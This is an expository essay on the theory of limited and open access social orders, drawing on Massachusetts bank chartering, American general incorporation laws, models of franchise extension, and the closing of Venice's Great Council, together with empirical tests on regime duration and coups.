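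Wallis (2008), in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, raises a deeper doubt about the sequence by suggesting that in limited access orders, powerful organisations shape the rules more than the reverse. If so, fair courts for elites may result from a balance among strong organisations, and cannot simply be their starting point. But the medieval guilds and town communities that van Bavel and colleagues describe existed for centuries before any society reached open access, so strong organisations cannot have been enough to bring it about quickly.

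One comparison does give the theory some support as a causal account. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war drove the formation of European states, as rulers competed to raise money and troops. North and colleagues reply that Spain and Russia also built large armies. Spain financed its forces through personal connections at court, and Russia paid its army in land. Neither country developed separate economic organisations like those in Britain and the Dutch Republic, and neither was among the first to reach open access. Military pressure alone therefore seems insufficient to produce open access, although there are too few cases to establish that the organisations made the difference.

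Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012), in *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, tested the conditions statistically. They combined existing measures of institutions into a score for each condition and compared the scores with income, democracy and inequality across countries. To estimate which variables influenced which, they relied on the variables fluctuating more in some groups of countries than in others, for example in former colonies compared with the rest. They found broad support for the theory. The three conditions affected economic and political outcomes to different degrees and affected one another.

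These results count against the view that the conditions are merely labels for rich democracies. But the study compares modern countries and does not follow any from limited to open access. North and colleagues had warned in 2006 that such comparisons might be "deeply misleading", because the same institution, such as an election, can work differently in the two kinds of order.

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn also report that the political scientist Robert Bates thinks the book classifies societies at length but contains too little about the forces that change them. They discuss work by Meisel and Ould Aoudia, who found two routes from slow to fast economic growth. One resembles the three doorsteps. On the other, which several Asian countries took, a strong government reduced uncertainty by coordinating economic activity, even though many dealings remained informal. This suggests a country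 can start growing quickly without first meeting the doorstep conditions, but it leaves open whether it can reach open access that way.

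## Why would elites extend their own rules to everyone else?

Elites who have met the doorstep conditions can deal safely with one another, but they still profit from keeping everyone else out. If anyone may open a bank, the existing banks earn less, and their owners lose some of the rent that kept them loyal to the coalition. North and colleagues therefore have to explain how a small increase in access could lead to a larger one, with each step benefiting the elites who allow it.

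The doorstep conditions themselves create some gains for elites who extend their rules. If only nobles can use the courts, a noble can't safely sign a long contract with anyone else. Letting merchants use the same courts gives him more people to trade with, and it takes little extra effort because the courts already exist. Similarly, a company's founders can sell shares more easily if the law protects every shareholder, including strangers. But these gains must outweigh the lost rents, and they must reach the people who could otherwise block the change.

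### Four ways wider access can pay

In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues describe four "transition mechanisms" that can make most elites better off as access opens. Of these, they think state revenue may be the most important. If new businesses pay taxes and the coalition shares the money, its members may gain more from the taxes than they lose to competitors, which would give them a reason to admit more businesses.

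Regulation can open one market while closing another. In the fourteenth century, the English government created a monopoly on raw wool exports but let anyone produce wool. Open production did not threaten the coalition, because most sheep grazed on aristocratic estates, but it allowed competitors to enter later. Representation can grow in a similar way. Adding a few voters or members to an existing parliament is easier than inventing a parliament, and each addition may make the next easier.

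The last mechanism is competition between countries. Ancient Greek cities relied on hoplites, heavily armed citizen infantry, and because they needed many of them, elites had a reason to widen political rights. Economic rivalry can have a similar effect. North and colleagues suggested that China's growth was making it easier for India's elites to accept reforms that opened access.

These sketches leave much unexplained. In the wool example, England still took roughly five hundred more years to reach open access. The best-documented case involves state revenue.

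### How Massachusetts opened its banks

In North and colleagues' short account, Massachusetts began taxing bank capital in the 1810s to limit the number of banks. The state then found that the tax brought in more than the dividends on the bank shares it owned, so it sold the shares and let new banks open freely. Later research supports the link between the tax and free entry but revises much of the rest of the account.

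Bank charters were valuable because banks lent much of their money to their own directors and friends. From 1799, only a chartered bank could issue banknotes, and the Federalist Party dominated the legislature that granted charters. Lu and Wallis (2017), in *Banks, Politics, and Political Parties*, compared lists of bankers with biographies of legislators. Of the 68 bankers they identified in 1810, 47 served in the legislature at some point, 38 as Federalists and only 5 as Democratic-Republicans, the rival party. The Democratic-Republicans held about 40 percent of the seats, but Federalist banks outnumbered theirs by about five to one. Many of the people the Federalists shut out were rich and powerful, including the Crowninshields, a family of Salem merchants.

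The Democratic-Republicans won full control in 1811 and tried to take the advantage in banking from their rivals. They chartered a bank for their supporters in Salem and a State Bank in Boston with three times the capital of any existing bank. The charters of all but one of the older banks were due to expire in 1812, and the new majority refused to renew them.

The Federalists won back the governorship and the lower house in 1812. Their opponents kept the Senate through the original "gerrymander", a redrawing of its districts in their own favour that Governor Elbridge Gerry had signed into law. Neither party could legislate alone, so the two renewed the old charters, but on the same terms as the State Bank's, including a tax on capital. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2016), in *States, Not Nation*, infer that the parties had at least an unspoken understanding to stop using bank charters against each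 other, though they know of no document recording one. Each side had seen that it could lose its banks by losing one election.

The tax was 1 percent a year of a bank's paid-in capital. When the Portland Bank did not pay, the state treasurer had the sheriff collect $1,500. The bank sued, arguing that its 1799 charter did not provide for any tax. In *Portland Bank vs. John T. Apthorp* (1815), Chief Justice Parker upheld the tax because it fell on all banks, and added that a tax on one company's capital alone would have been unjust.

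The tax changed what the state stood to gain from a new bank. According to *Banks and State Public Finance in the New Republic* (Sylla, Legler and Wallis, 1987), Massachusetts had invested $1 million in two banks by 1812. If competition had lowered the dividends on those shares by one percentage point, the state would have lost $10,000 a year, but it would have collected the same amount in tax from each additional $1 million of bank capital. Once it had sold its shares, it no longer had dividends to protect. Between 1825 and 1834, the tax provided over 60 percent of state revenue, and in most of those years the state collected no property or poll tax.

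In 1829, the Massachusetts legislature required all bank charters to be identical and extended any new privilege granted to one bank to all the others. By 1830, the state had less than 5 percent of the country's population but 20 percent of its banks.

The later studies differ from the 2006 version over motives. Lu and Wallis describe the tax as a reform meant to return some of the banks' profits to the public, not as a barrier to new banks. They link the sale of the state's shares to the tax's higher yield, but Sylla and colleagues say the state sold its shares to pay debts from the War of 1812. The revenue mechanism therefore better explains why Massachusetts kept banking open than why it opened banking in the first place. The opening began with a stand-off between two parties, each of which might soon be able to close the other's banks.

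New York took longer, perhaps because one faction was so much stronger there. Martin Van Buren, the future president, led a political machine that used bank charters to reward its supporters. In the 1830s, the legislature granted only about one in ten petitions for new banks. The machine collapsed after the financial panic of 1837, and in 1838 its opponents passed a law that let anyone who met certain conditions open a bank. Lamoreaux and Wallis say these opponents wanted to make sure the machine could never use charters this way again.

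A tax on bank capital does not always lead to free entry. Maryland introduced one at a fifth of the Massachusetts rate, but in the same package it required the banks to invest in a turnpike road and promised to charter no new banks in Baltimore until 1835. It later extended the promise to 1845 in return for money for another road.

Opening access did not ruin the existing bankers. Bank dividends in Massachusetts fell after 1812, but owners could still use their banks to get cheap credit for their other businesses. Lu and Wallis found that Boston's bankers remained about 50 percent richer than the city's other wealthy taxpayers from 1829 to 1859. Until the late 1840s, almost every bank whose directors they could identify had a past or future legislator on its board. Anyone could now seek a charter on the same terms, but for a generation mainly elites did so.

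### From special favours to general laws

By the 1790s, Britain, France, the Low Countries and the United States all had corporations that could outlive their members, but few people could form one. North and colleagues point out that governments could open access to corporations without inventing anything new, by granting more charters.

American legislatures were slow to do this because they used charters and other favours to win support. As Lamoreaux and Wallis explain in a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute, the Indiana legislature passed 550 acts in the year before the state adopted its 1851 constitution. About half helped particular local governments, and nearly 40 percent helped particular people or organisations, for example by granting a divorce or a company charter. Opposition parties called this corruption, but they did the same when they won office, because a party that gave up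 favours risked losing the next election.

A debt crisis broke this pattern. In the late 1830s, Indiana borrowed heavily to build a canal, and the canal's promoters won votes for it by adding smaller projects in other parts of the state. Several other states took similar risks. By the early 1840s, eight states and one territory had defaulted, and taxpayers resisted paying more to rescue them. Delegates to Indiana's constitutional convention blamed the way the legislature worked. They voted 91 to 16 to ban special laws on a long list of subjects. They also required all laws to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the state". By 1900, thirty-five states had similar provisions.

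Many states had first tried a weaker reform, a *general incorporation law*, which lets anyone who meets fixed conditions form a company without asking the legislature. Such laws did little on their own, because people with connections could still get better terms through a special charter. Pennsylvania passed one for manufacturing in 1849, and five years later fewer than a dozen companies had used it. In 1855, the legislature passed 196 private bills granting or amending business charters. Lamoreaux and Wallis conclude that general incorporation laws opened access significantly only where the constitution also banned special charters.

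Rival elites in Massachusetts had learned to fear one another, whereas in Indiana the pressure came largely from voting taxpayers who saw what political favours had cost them. Indiana fits less easily with the idea that elites open access for their own benefit, and it raises the question of why so many people outside the elite could vote.

### Why did elites share the vote?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites shared the vote because they feared revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only in occasional years of unrest. The elite can offer them money in those years, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. Extending the vote makes a promise of continued payments believable because it gives the poor lasting power over taxes and spending.

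Suppose a revolution would be worth 300 to the poor, and the elite could pay them 50 in any year when they threatened to revolt. If the poor can make the threat this year and in one in ten later years, and money due next year is again worth 90 percent of money today, the payments are worth only 95, so the poor would do better to revolt. The vote would be worth 350 if it secured them 35 a year forever, and they would accept it. But if they could threaten revolt in two in three later years, the payments would also be worth 350, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

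Their historical evidence is that unrest preceded or accompanied several major reforms, including those in Britain in 1832, France in 1848, and Germany and Sweden at the end of the First World War. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the British case more closely in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They mapped the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in 1830–31, and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831.

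In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many elites could gain from a wider vote even without a threat. Suppose a town of 1,000 people raises £1,000 in tax, and only 100 of them can vote. With this money, the council could build drains worth £5 to every resident. But if only 30 voters are undecided, a politician can win them over more easily by offering each £33 instead. The other 70 voters pay tax and get nothing. If everyone could vote and 300 were undecided, the same money would come to only £3.33 each, so the politician would do better to promise drains. The 70 neglected voters therefore gain by sharing the vote. The main evidence comes from nineteenth-century Britain, where towns spent more on public goods such as sanitation after the electoral reforms of the 1830s.

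Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the main conflict is between an established elite and newly rich groups such as merchants and industrialists. These groups have property but little political power, so they fear that the government will seize or tax what they own. Using data on many countries over about two centuries, Ansell and Samuels find that democracy was more likely to emerge where land was more equally distributed but incomes were more unequal. They interpret unequal incomes as a sign that new groups were growing rich.

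The three theories predict different results from extending the vote. If elites did it to prevent a revolution, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, more money should flow from rich to poor. Lizzeri and Persico expect spending to move from private favours to public goods, while Ansell and Samuels expect better protection for property, but not necessarily redistribution. British history gives each theory some support. The reform of 1832 followed riots, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most of the rioters still could not vote. This seems to fit Ansell and Samuels best, although Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that the concession separated the middle class from more radical workers.

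In all these accounts, the excluded had something that elites wanted or feared. New banks brought in taxes, and hoplites fought for their cities. Workers could revolt, and rising merchants could finance an opposition. In Lizzeri and Persico's account, the newcomers' votes made private favours too expensive. But usefulness alone was not enough. Women worked and paid taxes in all the modern societies discussed here, yet most of them waited decades longer than men for the vote. The excluded probably also needed a way to withhold what they offered, so it matters whether AI could replace their work.

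### How open access might sustain itself

A wider vote does not by itself create open access. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) argue in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* that widening the vote made political favours more common in the early United States. Elections made it less certain who would hold power, so parties gave their supporters more privileges to improve their chances of winning. Elections can also exist without real competition, as they did in Mexico for most of the twentieth century. North and colleagues point out that Mexicans could later make their elections more competitive without creating a new institution.

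According to Lamoreaux and Wallis, open access is stable because losing power does a group less harm. When the Massachusetts Federalists lost the election of 1811, they nearly lost their banks as well. Under the law of 1829, a defeated party gave up office but kept its banks on the same terms as everyone else. If no group has much to fear from a change of government, the losers can accept the result, and putting all the country's armed forces under the government's control becomes safer.

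Free entry also allows people to organise against those who seek favours. North and colleagues say that the spread of organised groups is good for an open access order, whereas Olson argued in 1982 that interest groups accumulate in stable societies and slow their economic growth. After the American states banned special laws, businesses that had sought private favours began to work together to influence general laws, and voluntary associations formed to oppose them.

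American experience supports only part of this argument. Competition did not stop the railroads from gaining great market power, and most states responded by setting up commissions to limit their rates and passing laws against monopolies. Lamoreaux and Wallis concede in their Cato Institute brief that corruption may even have increased in some ways. States also weakened the ban on special treatment in taxation. They began to remove constitutional limits on tax favours in the early twentieth century, and tax breaks to attract business are now an important part of state and local finance.

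## Why did Venice keep impersonal rules inside a closed elite?

In Massachusetts, two parties that could each close the other's banks ended up with a single law covering all banks. The leading families of Venice also had rivals they could not safely override, and they made elaborate rules to protect themselves from one another. But in the early fourteenth century they reserved the protection of those rules, along with the best offices and the richest trade, for their own descendants. The arrangement lasted until the republic fell in 1797.

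### From hereditary doges to a ruling council

Venetian citizens elected the doge, their head of state, for life, but in practice a few families held the office. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge between 810 and 1032 had a family tie to another doge, and most belonged to one of three dynasties.

Trade then made many more Venetians rich. In the 960s the Byzantine Empire regained control of the eastern Mediterranean, and Christian merchants could sail there more safely. Endorsing one of the doge's documents was a sign that a person had gained social standing, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59 percent of the names came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

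Doge Otto Orseolo had already given the two highest church posts to his brothers when, in 1026, he kept a member of the Flabanico family from becoming a bishop. Domenico Flabanico, a wealthy silk merchant, led a revolt that drove Otto into exile, and became doge himself in 1032. From then on, a doge could not appoint his successor and had to abide by the decisions of two judges. Both principles already existed on paper, but according to Puga and Trefler, later doges, most of them merchants, began to respect them.

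The next crisis came in 1171, when the Byzantine emperor seized 10,000 Venetians living in his lands. Doge Vitale Michiel II sent a fleet that failed to free them, and a mob killed him after it returned. The leading merchants used the opportunity to set up the Great Council, an elected assembly. It chose the doge's six councillors and made each new doge swear to a longer list of things he would not do. By 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without his councillors' approval.

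### How the colleganza made poor men rich

A voyage to Constantinople could double the money invested in it, but storms, pirates or a closed market could wipe it out. Many ambitious young men had no money to invest, but a contract called the *colleganza* let them trade with somebody else's. An investor in Venice supplied cash or goods, and a travelling merchant took them overseas, traded as he thought best and settled accounts when he returned. Usually the investor took three quarters of the profit and the traveller one quarter. The investor bore any loss, but he could not lose more than he had put in.

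In August 1199, Zaccaria Stagnario took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople for an investor named Giovanni Agadi. He would earn 75 pounds if he doubled the money, without risking any of his own. Stagnario was the grandson of a Croatian slave. By 1207 he held office in the Venetian colony at Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages.

Agadi had to trust Stagnario to come back. The contract made a traveller who broke its terms pay double, but he could sail out of reach of the Venetian courts. *The secret of Venetian success* (González de Lara, 2008) argues that merchants could still credibly promise not to run off with the money, because public institutions supported a system based on reputation.

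Commercial wealth could lead to a seat on the Great Council, so the contract also brought new families into politics. Established families had to compete with them in both commerce and politics.

### The closing of the Great Council

Historians call the closing of the council the *Serrata*. An early attempt failed in 1286, according to Benjamin Kohl's edition of the laws in Knapton, Law and Smith's *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (2014). The heads of the Council of Forty, a smaller governing body, proposed to bar from all councils any man whose paternal ancestors had never sat on one, unless he won special approval. The doge proposed keeping the existing procedure, and his proposal won by 82 votes to 48, with ten abstentions.

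The law that passed in February 1297 was milder. Anyone who had sat on the Great Council in the previous four years could return if at least twelve of the Forty voted for him. A newcomer also needed at least twelve votes, but three electors had to nominate him first, and they could do so only when the doge and his councillors asked them to.

Later laws made it harder to propose a new man. From 1300, a proposal needed the consent of a majority of the Forty, and from 1307 it needed 25 of the Forty and five of the doge's six councillors. By 1315, it needed five councillors, 30 of the Forty and two thirds of the Great Council. In 1317, the council set a fine of 300 lire, worth more than 90 gold ducats, for anyone who registered as eligible when he was not. The last of the laws, in 1323, made membership fully hereditary.

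Some Venetians fought back. In 1300 a popular commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber, apparently to kill several members, while armed supporters waited outside. The authorities had learned of the plot and executed all twelve that night. In June 1310, the nobles Baiamonte Tiepolo and Marco Querini led an armed revolt, which failed after an informer betrayed it and a storm kept the rebel columns from communicating. Within a month the government created the Council of Ten to hunt down their supporters. It became a permanent security council and by 1319 had its own police.

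The nobles also placated potential opponents by admitting them to the Great Council, which grew from an average of 415 members in 1261–96 to about 950 in 1323. Of the 257 families on it in 1323, 150 had held seats just before the closure, 31 had lost their seats in earlier years and regained them, and 76 had no recorded seats before 1297.

Puga and Trefler explain the order of these events with a model in which the council can exclude people only if it could defeat them in a revolt. Suppose each member counts for three outsiders in a fight, because the council controls the state's forces. If members make up 12 percent of the population and moderately wealthy men who hope to join make up 30 percent, the council can refuse them, because 3 × 12 is more than 30. But it can't yet bar outsiders from trade. That would harm the other 88 percent, and the council could defeat them only if its members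 made up at least 25 percent of the population. It must therefore admit more rich families before it restricts trade.

The model's sequence fits the dates. The council began closing politically in 1297, had admitted most of the new families by 1310 and restricted trade in the 1320s. However, the nobility never came close to a quarter of the population, so the proportions are wrong. The model therefore explains the order of the steps better than it explains why so small a group could carry them out.

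### Tracing families before and after

Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the council's surviving membership lists for 1261–96 and grouped them by family to find out what the established families had feared. At the start, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By 1293–96, 47 of the 162 had lost all their seats, and 50 new families held 13 percent. The Falier, a family that had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth, and the Caroso, a new family, rose to twenty-eighth. After the closure, families dropped out of the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate.

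Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and identified 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They counted a merchant as a commoner if nobody with his family name sat on the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
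| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The final drop came after a law of 1324 that forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. A man like Stagnario, who traded with other people's capital because he had little of his own, could no longer trade on any significant scale.

The contracts are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. None survive from 1262–1309, so we cannot tell from them when commoners' participation began to fall. All 34 of the latest contracts came from one notary, the priest Felice de Merlis, whose clients may not have been typical. Puga and Trefler therefore compared his own contracts from before and after the law. Commoners took part in 7 of 44 in 1317–23 and in 1 of 34 afterwards. With numbers this small, a drop of that size would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

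The galley trade is a clearer case. Galleys were fast, well-defended ships that carried silk, spices and bullion, the most profitable goods. In the 1320s the state took over the convoys, set their routes and sailing dates, and auctioned the use of each galley for one voyage. Only nobles could bid. Commoners could still trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

The auction treated all nobles alike, and at first a wide range of noble families benefited. In the years after 1380, two thirds of them took part in the galley trade. But a galley's cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, and the richest families began to pool their money through marriage. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty people from seventeen families owned 38 percent of the shares. They could also fix prices. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze told his son, who was in charge of a galley, to agree with the other operators on a low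 price for wool in Valencia. When they got home, they colluded again to sell it at a high price.

Puga and Trefler used records of 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 to rank families, placing a family higher if it often married into other highly ranked families. Every family in the top tenth of this ranking in the fifteenth century had been in the top quarter by council seats before the closure. None of the families that first gained seats during the closure became important in the marriage network.

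### The rules that bound the nobles

Nobles took great care to prevent any one family from capturing the state. From 1268 until the end of the republic, they elected the doge by a procedure that alternated lots with votes. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the ten rounds:

| Round | Number chosen | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | by lot from the Great Council |
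| 2 | 9 | by lot from the 30 |
| 3 | 40 | by the 9, with at least 7 votes |
| 4 | 12 | by lot from the 40 |
| 5 | 25 | by the 12, with at least 9 votes |
| 6 | 9 | by lot from the 25 |
| 7 | 45 | by the 9, with at least 7 votes |
| 8 | 11 | by lot from the 45 |
| 9 | 41 | by the 11, with at least 9 votes |
| 10 | the doge | by the 41, with at least 25 votes |

Suppose one faction has 60 percent of the Great Council and another has 40 percent. In a majority vote, the larger faction would always win. If nine members are chosen by lot and seven must agree, the larger faction has enough votes to decide alone only about 23 percent of the time, and the smaller one about 2.5 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, roughly three in four, the two have to compromise.

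Molinari argues that this shared power more fairly between factions and may have helped keep the republic stable. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, likewise find that the procedure gave minorities some chance, although more popular candidates were still more likely to win. They add that it offered some protection against corruption, because someone who wanted to buy the election could not know in advance whom to bribe.

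The historian Filippo de Vivo is more sceptical in the University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture*. He thinks the system ensured that the most prominent nobles would be among the final 41. He also describes an inner circle of families that repeatedly won seats on the Council of Ten. But the other nobles could resist, and in 1582 and 1628 the Great Council voted to restrict the Ten's powers severely.

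Most offices had short terms, and more powerful offices had shorter ones. Nobles wore identical robes to hide differences in wealth and voted with cloth ballots so nobody could hear which urn a ballot fell into.

### Why the nobles obeyed

No outside power made the nobles follow these rules. González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, point out that a ruler depends on other people to command his ships, collect his taxes and judge his subjects. If those people are strong enough to refuse, he has to respect their rights. Early Venice had no feudal lords, and many of its families had roughly similar resources. Doges who tried to become dictators usually began by attacking the great clans, and failed because the clans resisted together.

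The clans could still have fought one another, so they divided the government among many councils with overlapping powers, and each council could check some of the others. Committees chosen by lot nominated the important officials, and no family could have more than one member on a committee. An official could not serve two terms in a row. He had to report any wrongdoing he saw to the State Attorneys, who examined his own conduct when his term ended. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab 2016) similarly attributes Venice's prosperity under patrician rule to constraints such as term limits, oaths of office and the dispersal of power.

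A noble who helped a would-be dictator therefore risked his regular share of offices, and he expected most other nobles to resist. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier tried to overthrow the Great Council, and the Council of Ten quickly stopped him. Afterwards, executioners carrying swords walked behind the doge in official processions as a reminder that he was under the law.

Under this system, a noble's influence no longer depended on his clan's strength, and the clans gradually declined. González de Lara and colleagues argue that this united the nobles and made them better able to impose their will on everyone else. The rules that ended conflict inside the elite thus made it easier to exclude outsiders. England's Parliament also became better at overriding other people's rights once it restrained the Crown, but new groups kept gaining power there. González de Lara and colleagues acknowledge that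 they have no theory of when a powerful group will extend its rights to others.

Commoners got something from the arrangement. The nobles needed them to man the fleet and, according to González de Lara and colleagues, organised overseas trade so that all Venetians would benefit, at least before the closure. The University of Padua's *Lesson 20, held on December 01, 2022*, a lecture on the Serrata, adds that commoners kept equal civil rights after they lost their political ones. Some impersonal law therefore applied to them, but they had no say in making it, and it did not stop the nobles from taking the galley trade for themselves.

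### Did the closure narrow the elite or widen it?

The American historian Frederic Lane called the reform an enlargement. In his reading, the law of 1297 calmed the rivalry between factions by making the council bigger and its members' seats more secure. A family has more reason to fight if it might lose its place at the next annual election. Another University of Padua lecture links the reform to Venice's war against Genoa and argues that Venetians typically responded to a crisis by widening participation.

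Gerhard Rösch agreed with Puga and Trefler that a few families held most of the council seats before 1297, but he attributed the later revolts to personal motives rather than anger at the closure. This is plausible for the 1310 revolt, since its leaders were nobles. It is harder to believe of Boccono, a commoner who, according to Puga and Trefler, wanted to restore the rights of those the council had shut out.

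Stanley Chojnacki argued in 1973 that new families could still enter the elite for seventy or eighty years after 1297. His critics replied that most of these families had entered by 1310, and that averaging over the whole century hid this. Chojnacki later identified further closures after 1323, when the nobles tightened the definition of noble birth. Reinhold Mueller, Kohl's editor, reports in the volume edited by Knapton and colleagues that Kohl considered the essential rules complete by 1323.

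These accounts disagree more about motives than about events. Under the law of 1297, newcomers needed only the same twelve votes as existing members to join the council, so Lane is probably right that not all of the law's supporters were trying to keep newcomers out. But 48 men had voted for a hereditary council in 1286, and by the 1330s their side had won far more than it asked for then. Doubling the council's size also made the closure safer, because many of the people most able to resist it now had seats.

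### Equal votes and unequal fortunes

The nobles were nearly equal in votes and legal rights, but not in wealth. Plague in 1348 and wars with Genoa ruined many of them, and by one historian's estimate most nobles were poor. But poor nobles kept their votes in the Great Council, and in 1367 they used them to pass a law requiring the council to approve every candidate for a government job. The law passed on the fifth attempt, against the opposition of the richest families. Later laws reserved particular jobs for poor nobles.

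Dividing the jobs fairly required an exact definition of who was a noble. Poor nobles wanted a strict definition, but rich families would have preferred a loose one, because they liked to give posts to illegitimate sons and other relatives who were not noble. The council excluded illegitimate sons in 1367, ordered written lists of eligible children in 1414, and in 1422 barred the sons of mothers of "low or vile condition".

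The poorer nobles had the most to gain from equal treatment within the nobility, but they also had a strong reason to keep everyone else out, because equal treatment would have been worth much less to them if any Venetian could have applied for their jobs. The council made a few exceptions, such as in 1381, when it admitted families who had helped win the war against Genoa. But in 1600 the nobility still had at most about 2,500 men, in a city of nearly 200,000 people.

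## How well does the historical record support the theory?

The Venetian republic kept its basic form for centuries, but most regimes have fallen much sooner. Cox, North and Weingast's full figures for *The Violence Trap*, which Hall reproduces, show how many years regimes lasted in richer and poorer countries:

| Share of regimes | All countries | Poorer half | 75th–90th percentile of income | Richest tenth |
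|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth lasted no longer than | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| A quarter lasted no longer than | 3 | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| Half lasted no longer than | 8 | 7 | 12.5 | 60 |
| Three quarters lasted no longer than | 24 | 17 | 45.5 | 88 |
| Nine tenths lasted no longer than | 50 | 34 | 71 | 131 |

Median regime duration rises by only five and a half years between the poorer half of countries and the fairly rich group, then by more than forty-seven years between that group and the richest tenth. We would expect a jump like this if there were two kinds of society. But it could also reflect a large income gap between the last two groups, and even among the richest countries, a tenth of regimes lasted ten years or less.

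Regime lifespans depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities between 1789 and 2016. They cover a longer period, but they probably also count smaller changes as new regimes.

Civil wars show a similar divide. According to *The Logic of Political Violence*, more than a tenth of countries were in civil conflict in an average year since 1950. Most of these countries were poor, and the wars killed over fifteen million people. Simpler theories also predict more civil war in poor countries, since a poor man gives up less by joining a rebellion and a poor government can afford fewer police.

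### Why a complex economy might prevent coups

Cox, North and Weingast also tested a more specific idea. The limits on entry that create rents also keep an economy simple. Fighting does little damage to a simple economy, and the winner can easily take over its farms and mines. A car factory is worth much less to a general who captures it, because it depends on suppliers, customers and engineers who may not cooperate with him.

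In the earlier example of two armed leaders, the one with a 70 percent chance of winning would not keep the peace for less than 32. In a more complex economy, war might leave the winner 20 instead of 60, and he might lose 30 instead of 10 by fighting. War would then be worth 0.7 × 20 − 30 = −16 to him, so he would keep the peace even without a privilege.

A country needs a complex economy before it can safely give up rents, but the rents prevent such an economy from developing.

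Cox and his co-authors tested the link with violence using the Hidalgo-Hausmann index, which rates an economy as complex if it exports many products that few other countries can make. They found that complexity strongly deters coups, even after allowing for income and democracy. Coups might also make an economy simpler by driving industries away, so they repeated the test using the average complexity of each country's neighbours to predict its own, and got similar results. The second test assumes that complex neighbours affect coups only by making a country's own economy more complex. This is doubtful, because such neighbours are often peaceful and may threaten to stop trading with a military government.

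Stephen Broadberry and Wallis tested another of the theory's claims, that open access orders do well mainly by avoiding economic decline. Using annual data going back to the thirteenth century, they found in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017) that long-run performance improved mainly because economies shrank less often and less sharply, even though they usually grew more slowly in good years. This is stronger evidence than the book's comparison of rich and poor countries after 1950, because it follows economies over time. They conclude that institutions were the underlying cause, but new technology, the shift away from farming and changes in warfare happened over the same centuries, so the effect of institutions is hard to isolate.

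The historical record gives less support to the double balance. In *Varieties of Limited Access Orders* (2020), Esther Ademmer, Julia Langbein and Tanja Börzel measured political and economic access in seven post-Soviet states. They found that such regimes could remain stable with different degrees of political and economic access. The sample is small and the states have similar histories, but like Singapore, they suggest that an imbalance can last.

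### Nine developing countries

None of these tests examines whether privileges keep armed groups from fighting. *In the Shadow of Violence* (2012) studies this question in nine developing countries: Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zambia, Mozambique, the Philippines, India, Mexico, Chile and South Korea. The contributors looked at how politicians used control over economic privileges to limit violence and hold together coalitions of powerful organisations.

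The nine cases in *In the Shadow of Violence* differ considerably, as the chapter titles show. Kai Kaiser and Stephanie Wolters treat Congo as a fragile state, while Pallavi Roy describes India as having a "vulnerable maturity", based on the states of Maharashtra and West Bengal. Alberto Díaz-Cayeros emphasises entrenched insiders in Mexico. Only the chapters on Chile and South Korea are about a move to open access.

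Chile had moved backwards first. On King's College London's Governance Podcast, Weingast explains that the elected government of the early 1970s threatened large landowners with reforms that would in effect have confiscated their wealth. The landowners supported the 1973 military coup. Weingast concludes that a democracy has to limit what people can lose in an election, or some of them will prefer to fight. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, and Patricio Navia's chapter calls the country's move to open access "take two".

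The country studies are better at showing how the theory might work than at showing how often it fails. Three of the four editors had developed the theory, and the contributors applied it without systematically testing it against a rival. All nine countries were developing ones, so the book offers no comparison with how governments reward powerful groups in long-established rich democracies.

### Can rents make a country richer?

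North and colleagues report that some of the limited access orders they studied achieved substantial growth and reduced poverty. Gray and the economist Mushtaq Khan, who wrote the book's chapter on Bangladesh, think the theory cannot properly explain this success. Gray argues that dividing the world into limited and open orders lets North and colleagues keep judging real economies against a competitive market without rents. Rents in poor countries then appear mainly as something to accept in exchange for peace.

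Khan has long argued that some rents pay for learning. A new factory in a poor country may lose money for years while its managers and workers learn to match foreign competitors, and private lenders may be unwilling to cover the losses. A subsidy or a protected market can keep the factory going. But the rent has to depend on progress, or the owners can keep it without learning anything.

Bangladesh's clothing industry is one of Khan's examples. In the 1970s, rich countries limited clothing imports from established exporters such as South Korea, which raised prices. The limits did not yet apply to Bangladesh, so firms there could benefit from the higher prices. In 1979 the South Korean company Daewoo partnered with the Bangladeshi firm Desh and trained 130 of its workers. Most of them later took their skills to other clothing companies. Clothing became Bangladesh's main export.

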